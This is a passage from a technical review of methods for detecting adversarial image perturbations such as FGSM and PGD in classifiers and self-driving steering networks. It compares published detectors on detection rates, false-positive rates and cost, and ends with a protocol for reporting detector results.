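Wójcik and colleagues found that FGSM was easiest to detect in an early layer, while iterative attacks were easiest to detect in the last layers. They had expected deeper layers to separate attacked images better. They suggest that the features of FGSM images leave the normal range early in the network, whereas those of stronger attacks stay within it for several layers. A large, grainy perturbation would also be easy to detect in the first layers, before the network has discarded fine texture.

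Their test partly controlled for grain by grouping noisy copies of clean images with the clean ones, so a detector that responded equally to all noise would have lost accuracy.

### TERMon: eight summary features

Sateesan and Dushku (2026), in *TERMon*, tested a much simpler set of features at a smaller ε. TERMon is a hardware monitor for neural networks on small devices. Its main purpose is to detect corrupted weights, and it is cheap because it reads only eight numbers for each image:

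- the mean and standard deviation of the input image
- the mean activation and the share of zeros after the first convolutional layer
- the largest activation after the first fully connected layer
- the highest class probability, its lead over the second highest, and the entropy of the probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread

For each predicted class, the monitor stores a normal range for every number and flags an image if any number falls outside its range. To keep the false positive rate near 1%, Sateesan and Dushku allow each number an eighth of that rate, split evenly between the two ends of its range. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so only about three of them lie beyond each limit.

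The classifier was a small convolutional network with 84% accuracy on CIFAR-10. FGSM at ε = 8/255 fooled it on 3,233 of 4,000 test images. TERMon flagged 1.3% of those, or about 42 images. Its false-positive rate on clean images was 1.03%, so it would have flagged about 33 of 3,233 clean images.

A Mahalanobis score computed from the same eight numbers also detected FGSM images at close to the false-positive rate. Combining the numbers better therefore doesn't seem to be enough, probably because the attack barely changes them. FGSM brightens some pixels and darkens others, so the image's mean stays nearly the same. If the pixels have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the attack's signs are unrelated to brightness, a step of 8/255 raises the standard deviation to only 0.252. The output numbers can also look normal, since networks are often confident in their wrong answers.

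TERMon did somewhat better on PGD, the iterative attack, run for ten steps at the same ε. It flagged 16.1% of the successful attacks, compared with 4.1% when it used one global range for each number and 2.5% for the Mahalanobis score. The per-class ranges helped because the attack changes the predicted class, and some images then had numbers that were normal overall but unusual for the new class. Sateesan and Dushku do not claim that TERMon protects against attacks, and they did not test attackers who know how it works. TERMon's rule for combining several frames can't help with a single attacked image.

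Adding more features does not always improve detection much. The researchers added the average activation of every channel in all three convolutional layers, for a total of 232 features, and tested the Mahalanobis score on house-number images that the classifier had never seen. The detection rate rose only from 4.9% to 5.4%. For Gaussian features, the squared distance of clean images averages d, the number of features, with a standard deviation of √(2d). A shift that adds 9 to the squared distance is therefore 2.25 standard deviations with eight features but only 0.42 with 232. Extra features help only if the attack changes them enough to make up for the extra variation.

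### Testing whether the layers agree

The detector in *A Few Large Shifts* compares a network's layers with one another. It combines two tests, and all its parts are fitted to clean images.

The first method, recovery testing, uses small networks to reconstruct the features of earlier layers from those of the last layer. On clean images, the layers are usually consistent with each other and the reconstruction errors are similar across layers. If an attack has moved the last layer's features towards another class while an earlier layer still represents the original, the reconstruction of that earlier layer should be wrong.

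Suppose the error on the clean image is at most e. If the attack moves a layer's actual features and their reconstruction by distances that differ by more than 2e, the new error must exceed e by the triangle inequality. Yun and colleagues prove this for the case where the actual features move further, and the same argument covers the opposite case. An attack that moves both together can still keep the error low.

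The recovery score is

(ln n − H) · ln ē

where n is the number of reconstructed layers, ē is their mean squared error, and H is the entropy of the errors after a softmax function has turned them into shares that add up to 1. The first factor is zero when all layers have the same error and approaches ln n when one layer dominates. The score therefore combines the size of the errors with how concentrated they are.

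The second test, logit-layer testing, slightly transforms the image and compares the change in the class probabilities with the change in the features. The detector learns these transformations from clean images so that they disturb the features without changing the prediction much. An image scores high if its prediction is uncertain and changes a lot for a given change in the features. To combine the two tests, the detector converts each score to a standard normal value using its rank among clean scores, then adds the squares of the two values.

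On CIFAR-10, with a 110-layer ResNet and FGSM at ε = 0.05 on a 0 to 1 pixel scale (about 13 grey levels), the AUROC was 99.93% for the recovery test, 97.50% for the logit test and 99.85% for the combination. On ImageNet with a DenseNet, the combination reached 97.60%.

Yun and colleagues also varied ε from 0.01 to 0.1 (about 2.6 to 26 grey levels), using a detector with less training. As ε grew, the recovery test and the combined score generally improved, while the logit test often got worse. The trends varied by attack, but they suggest that the logit test is most useful when the perturbation is small.

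At ε = 8/255, the combined score detected 57.7% of FGSM images at a 1% false-positive rate, 86.8% at 5% and 95.4% at 10%. Random noise of the same size, which left the predictions unchanged, exceeded the 1% threshold on only 1.05% of images. This is good evidence that the detector responds to more than graininess. However, noise at 32/255 raised the false-positive rate to 12.4%.

An attacker who knows the detector can usually avoid it. In one test at 8/255, an iterative attack raised the classifier's loss while lowering the combined score. With the threshold set at a 5% false-positive rate, 77% to 79% of the images originally classified correctly were misclassified without being flagged.

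The recovery test needs no class labels or class means, so it could be fitted to a steering network without grouping the angles into classes. The logit test would need a replacement for the class probabilities.

### Why the results differ so much

| Detector | FGSM size | Trained on attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, Lee and colleagues | 0.21 and 0.25, scale not stated | yes | AUROC 99.6% to 99.9% |
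| Layer autoencoders, Wójcik and colleagues | same | yes | AUROC 99.8% to 100% |
| Layer autoencoders, Wójcik and colleagues | same | no | AUROC 78% to 99% |
| Layer agreement, Yun and colleagues | 0.05 | no | AUROC 99.85% on CIFAR-10 |
| Layer agreement, Yun and colleagues | 8/255 | no | 57.7% detected at 1% false positives |
| TERMon, Sateesan and Dushku | 8/255 | no | 1.3% detected at 1.03% false positives |

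Part of the gap comes from the choice of measure. Under the equal-spread Gaussian assumption, a detection rate of 57.7% at 1% false positives corresponds to an AUROC of about 96%, which sounds much better. With real scores, the two measures can differ even more. Sateesan and Dushku found that output entropy separated the house-number images from clean CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 83.6%, but detected only 2.8% of them at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with the roughly 17% that the Gaussian formula predicts. Some clean images are hard to classify and also have high entropy, which pushes the threshold up.

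The choice of features matters more. The detectors in the last two rows of the table were tested at the same ε on the same image set, and neither was trained on attacks. The one that used the full features of many layers detected over half of the attacked images, while the one that used eight summary numbers, which contain far less information, detected almost none. The classifiers also differed, so the comparison isn't perfect.

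Training the detector on attacked images also has a large effect. For DenseNet on CIFAR-10, Wójcik and colleagues trained a detector on attacked images using only the reconstruction error and bottleneck length from each layer, and its AUROC was 99.0%. An isolation forest that used the same two measurements but was trained only on clean images had an AUROC of 78.4%. The first detector had an advantage because it was trained on the same attack, at the same ε, that it was tested on. When Lee and colleagues trained on FGSM and tested on DeepFool, an iterative attack that searches for a small change, the AUROC for ResNet on CIFAR-10 was 78%, compared with 92% when they trained on DeepFool.

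A smaller ε should make all these detectors less reliable, but the four studies give no detection rates for FGSM at one or two grey levels. The detectors' near-perfect scores all come from larger values of ε.

Counting only successful attacks has a smaller effect. The published accuracies imply that, at 8/255 and a 1% false-positive rate, the layer-agreement detector flagged about 62% of the attacked images that the classifier got wrong and 47% of those it still got right. TERMon's result covers only successful attacks and is still close to chance.

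The choice of clean images can also matter. Wójcik and colleagues, following the procedure of Lee and colleagues, kept only clean and noisy images that the classifier got right, which probably removed many of the difficult images that cause false alarms. A deployed detector has to score those images too, because nobody knows in advance which ones the classifier will get wrong.

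## Scoring the prediction: consistency checks and trained detectors

For a small FGSM step, it is more useful to estimate whether the model's output is reliable than to measure how unusual the image is, as a novelty score is meant to do. Consistency checks alter the image slightly and measure how much the output changes. Trained detectors learn from examples of attacked images or wrong outputs.

### How a steering angle can give an attack away

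Let f be a steering network and T a mild transformation, such as a slight blur. A simple consistency score is the distance between the predicted angles before and after the blur:

s(x) = |f(x) − f(T(x))|

Suppose the blur moves the predictions for clean images by 1 degree on average, with a standard deviation of 1 degree. Suppose also that it removes most of the perturbation from attacked images, which moves the predicted angle back by 20 degrees on average. The separation is then (20 − 1)/1, or 19, even if nobody can see the difference between the attacked and clean images. By comparison, the illustrative separation for reconstruction error at 2 grey levels was 0.06.

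These scores can't be negative, so a Gaussian is a poor model for the scores of clean images. Their mean and standard deviation are equal, as in an exponential distribution. If they follow that distribution, 1% of clean images score above 4.6 degrees. A threshold at that value would miss an attack that moves the steering by 3 degrees, but that attack also does less damage than one the threshold would catch.

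The check works only if the transformation undoes the attack and leaves clean outputs nearly unchanged. If the blur removed a tenth of the attack, the angle would move back by about 2 degrees and the separation would fall to 1. A much stronger blur might remove the whole attack but move clean predictions by 10 degrees, with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, which would again give a separation of 1.

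A slight blur can meet both conditions because an FGSM pattern depends on matching the sign of the gradient at each pixel. Averaging each pixel with three neighbours keeps a quarter of that pixel's own step and adds a quarter of each neighbour's. If the neighbours' signs are unrelated to the gradient at that pixel, their contributions mostly cancel over the whole image, and the output shift falls to about a quarter of its original size. The blur changes the picture much less, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values. But gradients often have the same sign over small patches, and then blurring removes less of the attack's effect.

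This score should also stay low for harmless random noise. Random noise with the same ε hardly changes the steering angle, so removing the noise hardly changes it either.

### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, applied this idea to image classifiers. Their detector runs the classifier on the original image and on a "squeezed" copy with less detail, then flags the image if the two sets of class probabilities differ by more than a threshold. One way to measure the difference is to add up the absolute changes in each class's probability. If the probabilities go from 90% cat and 10% dog to 20% cat and 80% dog, the difference is 1.4 out of a maximum of 2.

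"Feature Squeezing" tests two kinds of squeezing. The first reduces the bit depth, so that each pixel has fewer possible values. The second smooths the image, either by replacing every pixel with the median of a small window around it or by averaging similar patches from a wider area (non-local means).

For each set of images, they attacked 100 pictures that the classifier had originally got right. The FGSM step on CIFAR-10 was about 4 grey levels. The classifier's accuracy after squeezing was:

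| Squeezing on CIFAR-10 | FGSM images | Images from Carlini and Wagner's Euclidean attack | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 0% | 94.8% |
| 5 bits per colour | 17% | 40% | 94.6% |
| 4 bits per colour | 21% | 84% | 93.1% |
| 2 by 2 median | 38% | 87% | 89.3% |
| Non-local means | 27% | 84% | 91.2% |

Reducing the bit depth restored few of the FGSM images. With 4 bits, the remaining values are 17 grey levels apart, so a step of 4 grey levels changes the rounded value of only about 4 in 17 pixels, but each of those pixels jumps by 17 levels. The average change is still 4 levels in the direction of the FGSM step, so to first order the shift in the output remains. Ordinary 8-bit rounding, by contrast, erases steps smaller than half a grey level.

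Nearly all pixels in handwritten digits are close to black or white, so even an FGSM step of 77 grey levels rarely carries one past the midpoint. Rounding each pixel to pure black or white therefore removes most of the attack. On MNIST, rounding raised accuracy on FGSM images from 54% to 92%. On ImageNet photographs, with a step of 2 grey levels, reducing the images to 4 bits raised accuracy from 1% to only 5%.

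The median filter restores more FGSM images but lowers accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images by 5.5 percentage points, so it changes the predicted class of at least 5.5% of them. A detector that flagged every change of class would have a false-positive rate at least that high.

Xu and colleagues report that combinations of squeezers detected 98% of attacks on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with about 5% false positives. These figures cover eleven attacks, many much easier to undo than FGSM. Liu and colleagues give lower rates for FGSM alone. They cite 43% for ImageNet. In their own comparison, apparently on CIFAR-10, feature squeezing detected 29% of FGSM images at 8 grey levels and 35% at 16, also with about 5% false positives.

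Feature squeezing did even worse on PGD. It detected 8.2% of PGD images with perturbations of 8 grey levels but only 0.2% at 16, far below the false-positive rate. With a larger perturbation, an iterative attack can push the image so far into the wrong class that slight smoothing no longer changes the prediction. Predictions for the attacked image are then more consistent than those for many clean images.

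Heavier compression doesn't necessarily solve this. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with FGSM perturbations of 16 grey levels, in which JPEG compression at a quality of 10 out of 100 undid at most 30% of the successful attacks.

### Comparing predictions before and after an autoencoder

An autoencoder can replace the blur. Meng and Chen's MagNet uses both reconstruction error and the difference between the classifier's predictions for an image and its reconstruction. It also passes images through an autoencoder before classifying them, to remove perturbations. MagNet caught less than 1% of FGSM images at 8 grey levels, but Liu and colleagues report only its overall detection rate, so it is unclear how much the prediction comparison contributed.

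In *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions*, Vacanti and Van Looveren (2020) argue against training the autoencoder with pixel error for this task, because an autoencoder that copies its input well may copy the perturbation too. They instead train it to produce an image that receives the same class probabilities as the original, whatever the image looks like.

The training loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two predictions. If the classifier gives class k the probability pₖ for the original image and qₖ for the rebuilt one, the divergence is

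KL = Σ pₖ · ln(pₖ/qₖ)

The KL divergence between the classifier's predictions for an image and for its rebuilt version is zero when the predictions are identical. If the classifier gives a clean cat image 90% cat and 10% dog, and gives the rebuilt image 80% cat and 20% dog, the divergence is about 0.04. If an attack changes the prediction for the original image to 10% cat and 90% dog while the prediction for the rebuilt image stays the same, the divergence rises to about 1.15.

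The two researchers worked at Seldon Technologies, a London company that distributes the method as open-source software. According to its documentation, Seldon's *Adversarial Auto-Encoder*, the procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Freeze the classifier's weights. The method needs the classifier's probabilities and its gradients, but no labels and no attacked images.

2. Train the autoencoder on clean images to minimize the KL divergence. By default, the pixel error has a weight of zero.

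3. Compute the divergence for a batch of normal images and set the threshold, for example at the 95th percentile. Seldon suggests going below the maximum because the classifier gets some training images wrong, and the autoencoder may rebuild those in a way that produces the right class and therefore a high score.

4. Flag any image above the threshold. The system can then use the prediction for the rebuilt image in place of the original one.

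The bottleneck is essential because an autoencoder that simply copied its input would match the predictions perfectly during training but give every attacked image a score of zero. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder compresses 3,072 pixel values into 40 bottleneck values, so it can't make an exact copy. Its rebuilt images look like noise to a person.

Vacanti and Van Looveren compared the two kinds of training by classifying the rebuilt versions of attacked images. The accuracies for FGSM at ε = 0.1 were:

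| Classifier | Clean images | Attacked images | Rebuilt, pixel-error training | Rebuilt, KL training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 99.3% | 91.1% | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 80.2% | 0.4% | 59.0% | 75.5% |
| 56-layer ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 93.2% | 1.4% | 16.2% | 78.8% |

The large gap for the ResNet may have a different cause from the one the paper gives. When the autoencoder was trained on pixel error, the ResNet's accuracy on reconstructed images stayed between 16.1% and 16.6% for three quite different attacks and for FGSM at ε = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If the perturbation had survived reconstruction, a stronger attack should have lowered the accuracy. More likely, the autoencoder removed the attacks but also lost details that the ResNet needs, so the ResNet would misclassify reconstructed clean images as well. In that case, the pixel-error autoencoder undoes the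 attack but changes the ResNet's outputs on clean images, and KL training fixes the second problem.

The size of these attacks is uncertain. The CIFAR-10 classifiers take images that are each normalized by their own mean and standard deviation. If ε is in those units, 0.1 is only 5 or 6 grey levels, rather than the 26 it would be on the 0 to 1 scale. The CIFAR-10 results also hardly changed as ε tripled, which may be because the attack software searched for the smallest successful step up to ε. In that case, the real perturbations would be smaller than ε.

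The detection AUROC for the ResNet was 93.0% for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 88.8% for SLIDE, an iterative attack that limits the sum of the absolute pixel changes. For FGSM, the AUROC rose slightly with ε.

Another experiment used CIFAR-10-C, a set of photographs with added noise, blur, brightness changes and other ordinary corruptions, to test whether the score tracks damage to the prediction or just the appearance of the image. Images whose predicted class changed from right to wrong had average scores 2.9 to 5.9 times as high as images whose prediction didn't change. Reconstruction error can't reliably separate these two groups.

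For a steering network, the squared difference between the two predicted angles could replace the KL divergence. But a single angle would give the autoencoder much less to match than a set of class probabilities. The autoencoder might learn to estimate the angle and draw any pattern that produces it, effectively becoming a second steering network. Attacks often transfer between networks, so some would then shift both predictions together and leave the score low.

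The two-signal detector from Liu and colleagues combines a prediction distance with reconstruction error. On CIFAR-10, the distance is the KL divergence. On ImageNet, where the probabilities are spread over 1,000 classes, the distance is 1 if the predicted class changes and 0 if it doesn't.

The detector caught every FGSM image on both datasets at ε = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 (26 to 77 grey levels). But the ImageNet test had only 50 clean images, and the reported precision of about 78% implies that the detector flagged 14 of them, a false-positive rate of 28%.

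### The odds test

The transformation can also be random noise. The odds test, which Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann published in 2019, adds noise to an image many times and measures how the differences between the classifier's class scores change on average.

The test uses the log-odds, the difference between the scores that the network gives two classes before converting them to probabilities. Suppose an image predicted as "dog" has a score of 5 for dog and 2 for cat. The log-odds of cat against dog are 2 − 5, or −3. If adding noise to the image changes the average scores to 4 for dog and 3.5 for cat, the log-odds rise by 2.5. If the same noise raises them by an average of only 0.3 for ordinary dog pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the image's rise is 4.4 standard deviations above that average. A large rise towards "cat" suggests that the image showed a cat before someone attacked it.

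Wójcik and colleagues ran the odds test on the same networks and image sets as their own detector, with these AUROCs:

| Network and images | FGSM | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 45.2% | 97.9% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 43.2% | 96.9% |
| DenseNet, SVHN | 56.1% | 99.3% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 46.3% | 96.2% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 38.3% | 93.7% |
| ResNet, SVHN | 65.1% | 99.1% |

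The test detected PGD images very well but was close to chance on FGSM images, which tended to score lower than clean ones in four of the six cases. One possible explanation is that PGD tunes its perturbation so finely that a little noise disrupts it, while a single large FGSM step can move the image to a region where noise is less likely to change the wrong prediction. The clean set also included noisy copies of clean images, which may have raised the clean scores, but this can't fully explain the poor FGSM result because PGD images were compared with the same clean set.

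Feature squeezing had the opposite problem and did very poorly on PGD. The images and settings differed, but the choice of measurement may also matter. If noise or smoothing changes the log-odds of the true class from −20 to −10, its probability relative to the wrong class rises from about two in a billion to about 45 in a million. This change is large when comparing log-odds but hardly noticeable when comparing probabilities.

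The odds test is also slow, since its original version runs the classifier 256 times for every image. With a camera that takes 30 frames a second, each run would have to take about 0.13 milliseconds, unless the hardware can process many noisy copies at once.

The 2025 logit-layer test from Yun and colleagues is a less arbitrary version of the same idea, using learned transformations instead of random noise.

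### Comparing frames, tasks and models

Video provides a natural transformation, because the previous frame is a slightly different picture of the same road. A detector can subtract one predicted angle from the next with very little computation. If the angle normally changes by about 1 degree between frames, a jump of 26 degrees stands out.

FGSM with a squared-error loss may be especially easy to detect by comparing predictions across frames. It pushes the prediction further in the direction of the network's existing error, which can change from frame to frame, so the steering may jump from side to side. If an attack always pushes in the same direction, the comparison might flag the first attacked frame, but later ones would agree with one another. An attacker could also avoid the first jump by raising ε gradually. UniAda's attack persists across frames because it uses a single pattern for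 a whole video. A fair test of frame consistency should therefore attack complete clips and count how many frames the detector flags after the first.

Some driving systems also compute several outputs from the same image. If the lane map shows a nearly straight road but the steering output is 26 degrees, at least one of them is wrong. This check works only if the attack changes one output more than the other. An FGSM pattern computed from the steering loss is not directly designed to change the lane map to match the wrong steering angle, but it may damage both outputs if they share early layers. It is also unclear which output to trust when they disagree.

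A detector can also compare the network's prediction with that of a separate network trained for the same task. This works less well against attacks that transfer between networks, since both may make the same mistake. Dropout, a training technique that switches off random units, needs only one network. A detector can leave it on after training to get many slightly different predictions. Xu and colleagues describe an earlier detector by Feinman and colleagues that uses disagreement among these predictions. Liu and colleagues tested this disagreement combined with a measure of how unusual the features are. The combination detected 35% of FGSM images perturbed by 8 grey levels, with 7.3% false positives.

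### Training a small network to recognize attacks

The consistency checks need only clean images. A tester with the network's weights can also generate thousands of attacked images and train a detector on them.

In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier in the usual way and froze its weights. They then made an attacked copy of every training image and trained a small convolutional network to tell originals from copies using the features at one of the classifier's layers. For FGSM, a middle layer worked best. They suggest this is because it combines fairly abstract features with the full spatial resolution, which later layers lose.

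This study tested small FGSM perturbations of 1 to 4 grey levels on CIFAR-10 and of 2, 4 and 6 on photographs from ten ImageNet classes. On CIFAR-10, the detector was over 80% accurate for every attack that brought the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and over 90% accurate for those that brought it below 10%. On the ImageNet photographs, it was at least 85% accurate for all attacks except one version of an iterative attack, where it was no better than chance.

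These accuracies come from test sets with equal numbers of clean and attacked images, so they allow many false alarms. If the scores are Gaussian with equal spread, 90% accuracy corresponds to a detection rate of about 59% at a 1% false-positive rate, and 80% accuracy to about 26%. Both rates are still far higher than the 1.2% that the illustrative reconstruction error detected at 2 grey levels.

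A detector's accuracy depends on the attack used to train it. Detectors trained on small FGSM steps worked reasonably well on larger ones, but detectors trained on large steps did poorly on small ones. On the ImageNet photographs, the FGSM-trained detector was 89% accurate on FGSM but only 61% accurate on the Euclidean-norm version of DeepFool. A detector trained on the maximum-norm version of DeepFool, a stronger attack, was also 89% accurate on FGSM. On CIFAR-10, however, detectors trained on DeepFool did poorly on other attacks.

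Metzen and colleagues think the detector works because attacks regularly move images off the data manifold towards a nearby class boundary, and the detector may learn which directions lead there. But the main test compared attacked images only with their originals, so the detector may also have learned to recognize added grain. Testing it on images with random-sign noise at the same ε would show how much each explanation contributes.

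### Distinguishing wrong predictions from harmless changes

The Metzen detector is meant to flag altered images, even those the classifier still gets right. Lust and Condurache (2023), in *GIT*, instead trained a detector to recognize wrong predictions. They counted correctly classified images as negatives, whether clean or altered.

GIT combines a consistency check with the network's internal gradients. It makes four altered copies of the image, using three smoothing filters and an autoencoder, and keeps the original. For each version, it measures the loss as if the network's prediction for the original image were the correct answer. If the network predicted "dog" and gives a blurred copy a 95% probability of being a dog, the cross-entropy loss is 0.05. If that probability is 5%, the loss is 3.0.

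Backpropagation then computes the gradient of this loss with respect to each of the network's weights. A large gradient suggests that the original prediction conflicts with what the network computes from the altered copy. GIT adds up the absolute gradients in each layer and gives the totals for each version of the image to a separate logistic regression. A final logistic regression combines the results.

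With the detectors trained on FGSM images, the AUROCs for FGSM on ResNet classifiers were:

| Images | Mahalanobis distance | GIT |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.5% | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.4% | 92.2% |
| SVHN | 74.2% | 91.8% |
| ImageNet | 57.9% | 84.6% |

The Mahalanobis detector had scored above 99% on the first three image sets in Lee and colleagues' tests. The set-ups differ in several ways, but the new negatives probably explain much of the drop. A detector that flags every altered image scores almost perfectly when all of those images are misclassified, but its score falls sharply when the test includes some that are still classified correctly.

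GIT also detected ordinary mistakes on unaltered images, with AUROCs from 81% to 89%, although its training examples came from FGSM. Lust and Condurache report that it also worked for an object detector on KITTI, a dataset of road scenes.

### Predicting the steering error

Chen and colleagues went a step further and trained a network to predict the size of the steering error itself. If p(x) is the predicted angle and y the human driver's angle, the target is

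n(x) = |y − p(x)|

On the road, y is unknown, so the error predictor estimates n(x) from the VisualBackProp saliency map and the vector of ten values that feeds the steering network's output unit. It passes each input through separate layers, combines the results and outputs one number.

The error predictor can detect a mismatch between layers, such as a saliency map of a straight road paired with a vector that normally goes with a sharp bend.

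The two networks train together. For each batch of images, the program:

1. updates the steering network, using the human driver's angles
2. extracts the saliency maps and ten-value vectors, and trains the error predictor on the clean images
3. makes FGSM copies of the batch with ε = 0.02
4. trains the error predictor on those copies, without updating the steering network

The error predictor's gradients never reach the steering network, so adding the detector doesn't change how the car steers.

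Chen and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time and plotted the scores again. The histograms of training images and FGSM images overlapped more in each case:

- With the raw image in place of the saliency map, the scores resembled those of the earlier autoencoders.
- Without FGSM images in training, the predictor had no examples of what an attack does. A network that has seen only small steering errors has little reason to predict a large one.
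- When the steering network finished training before the error predictor started, the predictor saw less variety. A half-trained steering network makes many kinds of mistakes, and a finished one makes few on its training images.

According to the paper, the full method separated the two groups so well that the threshold was hardly necessary. The error it predicted rose with ε, roughly in line with the actual error, and also rose when the researchers brightened the images without attacking them.

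The comparison with autoencoders was uneven, though, because the error predictor was trained on FGSM images and the autoencoders it outperformed were trained only on clean ones. The version trained without FGSM images is a fairer match, and it did worse than the complete method. The histograms don't show how much of the advantage over autoencoders would remain without that training. The plots also compare attacked images with training images, which may make the separation look larger than it would be on new roads.

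A stronger test would use drives, attacks and values of ε that were not in the training set. Steps below ε = 0.02 seem especially worth checking, because Metzen and colleagues found that their detectors transferred poorly from large steps to small ones.

### Requirements, costs and blind spots

An extra run in the table means one more pass of an image through the perception network.

| Method | What it needs | Cost per image | What it misses |
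|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | clean images to set the threshold | one extra run per squeezer | most FGSM images at 8 and 16 grey levels; nearly all PGD images at 16 |
| MagNet | autoencoders trained on clean images | autoencoder passes and extra runs | nearly all FGSM images at 8 and 16 grey levels |
| Prediction-matching autoencoder | clean images and the classifier's gradients during training | one autoencoder pass and one extra run | attacks that also change the prediction for the rebuilt image |
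| Two-signal detector, Liu and colleagues | an autoencoder and isolation forest fitted to clean images | about 0.2 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image | 15% to 21% of Carlini and Wagner's attacks on CIFAR-10, with 10% false positives |
| Odds test | statistics from clean images for each pair of classes | 256 runs in the original version | most FGSM images |
| Frame comparison | the previous output | one subtraction | steady attacks, after the first frame |
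| Subnetwork, Metzen and colleagues | many attacked images and access to internal features | one pass through a small network | attacks unlike those in training, including smaller steps |
| GIT | examples of right and wrong predictions | five forward and five backward passes, plus filters and an autoencoder | wrong predictions that stay the same under every transformation |
| Error predictor, Chen and colleagues | correct steering angles and FGSM images | one saliency map and one pass through a small network | possibly attacks unlike FGSM, which the study did not test |

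## Setting the threshold and judging a detector

A false-positive rate of 1% is too high for a detector that scores every frame from a car's camera. At 30 frames a second, the camera produces 1,800 frames a minute, so the detector raises 18 false alarms a minute, or 1,080 an hour, when nobody is attacking. No driver could take those alarms seriously, and a car that braked at each one would be unusable.

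### Precision when attacks are rare

Precision is the share of alarms that come from real attacks. If a share π of all frames is attacked, and the detector has detection rate D and false-positive rate F, then

precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

At 8/255, the layer-agreement detector from Yun and colleagues caught 57.7% of FGSM images at a 1% false-positive rate. Suppose an attacker alters one frame in 100,000. Ten million frames, or about 93 hours of video, then contain 100 attacked frames, and the detector flags about 58 of them. It also flags about 100,000 clean frames, so only one alarm in roughly 1,700 is real. Even if the detector caught every attack, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. For half the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about six in a million.

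On a test set with equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the same detector would have a precision of 98%. Precision measured on a balanced test set therefore doesn't predict precision on the road. The detection rate and false-positive rate don't depend on π, so a reader can use them to calculate the precision for any assumed frequency of attacks.

### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC is the detection rate averaged over every false-positive rate from 0% to 100%. If a detector must keep its false-positive rate at or below 1%, only the first hundredth of that range is relevant, and it can contribute at most 0.01 to the AUROC.

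Suppose that 5% of clean images are difficult scenes that score higher than every attacked image, and that the other 95% score lower than every attacked image. The AUROC is then 0.95. But the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate lies among the scores of the difficult scenes, above those of all attacked images, so the detector misses every attack. If the clean and attacked scores were instead Gaussian with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.95 would correspond to a 50% detection rate at the same false-positive rate.

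Something similar happened when Sateesan and Dushku tested output entropy. They recommend testing a candidate feature at the false-positive rate at which it will be used.

### Combining several frames

A detector can reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence. TERMon, the hardware monitor from Sateesan and Dushku, raises an alarm when it has flagged at least two of the last three inputs. If it flags each frame independently with probability p, the probability of an alarm in any three-frame window is

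3p²(1 − p) + p³

The first term covers the three ways to flag exactly two frames, and the second covers flagging all three. For p = 0.01, the result is about 0.0003. At 30 frames a second, this gives about 20 separate false alarms an hour instead of 1,080.

| Input | Share of frames flagged | Probability of an alarm per window |
|---|---|---|
| Clean frames, 1% false positives | 0.010 | 0.0003 |
| FGSM at 8/255, TERMon | 0.013 | 0.0005 |
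| PGD at 8/255, TERMon | 0.161 | 0.07 |
| FGSM at 8/255, layer agreement | 0.577 | 0.61 |
| Weakest harmful weight fault, TERMon | 0.665 | 0.74 |

*The last column assumes that the detector flags frames independently.*

Sateesan and Dushku designed the rule for corrupted weights, which affect every later prediction. Even the weakest harmful fault in their tests made TERMon flag two thirds of the inputs, and the rule would detect it within twelve inputs with at least 99% probability.

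The rule can't make up for a detector that barely responds to an attack. When p is small, the alarm probability is about 3p², so an attack that multiplies p by 1.3 multiplies the alarm probability by only 1.7. With every frame attacked, TERMon would take more than a minute and a half on average to raise its first alarm, compared with just under three minutes on clean video, so an alarm would be very weak evidence of an attack.

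Counting flags over a longer period would help in principle, but telling a flag rate of 1.3% from 1% with 1% false alarms and 90% detection takes about 16,000 independent frames, or nearly nine minutes of attacked video. TERMon's 1.3% also comes from only about 42 flagged images, so sampling variation could easily explain the gap from its clean rate of 1.03%.

Stricter rules make the FGSM attack take longer to detect. Sateesan and Dushku calculate that a four-of-six rule would give one false alarm in 9.2 million inputs, or about 85 hours of video. It would still detect the weakest harmful fault within twelve inputs 93.6% of the time, but the expected wait to detect the FGSM attack would be more than a day.

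These calculations all assume independent frames, but neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. If a patch of broken shadow triggers the detector in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. Suppose the detector still flags 1% of clean frames, but a flagged frame is followed by another flagged frame 80% of the time. The alarm probability per window then rises from 0.0003 to 0.0096, and the number of separate false alarms rises from about 20 an hour to about 170.

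Correlation between frames also hurts detection on attacked video, since a detector that misses one frame of a steady attack will probably miss the next. Frames taken one second apart would be less alike, but three of them span two seconds, in which a car at 108 km/h travels 60 metres. Sateesan and Dushku say that choosing a rule for a real system requires a test on clean inputs in their original order. That test measures false alarms per hour directly, without assuming independence.

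### A reporting protocol

The following procedure gives a reader enough information to compare detectors and to estimate how one would behave in use.

1. Choose the false-positive rates before looking at any attacked images. Rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5% cover most uses.

2. Set the thresholds on clean drives that neither the perception network nor the detector trained on, then measure the false-positive rate on a further set of clean drives. If the detector flags none of n independent clean frames, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 independent frames, and far more consecutive ones.

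3. Give the detection rate for each ε separately, at each false-positive rate. Steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels are a reasonable minimum. State the number of images behind every percentage.

4. Report the attacks that moved the output by more than the chosen tolerance separately from those that didn't.

5. Add a row for random-sign noise of the same size.

6. If the detector trained on attacked images, test it on attacks and values of ε that were not in its training data, and name both sets.

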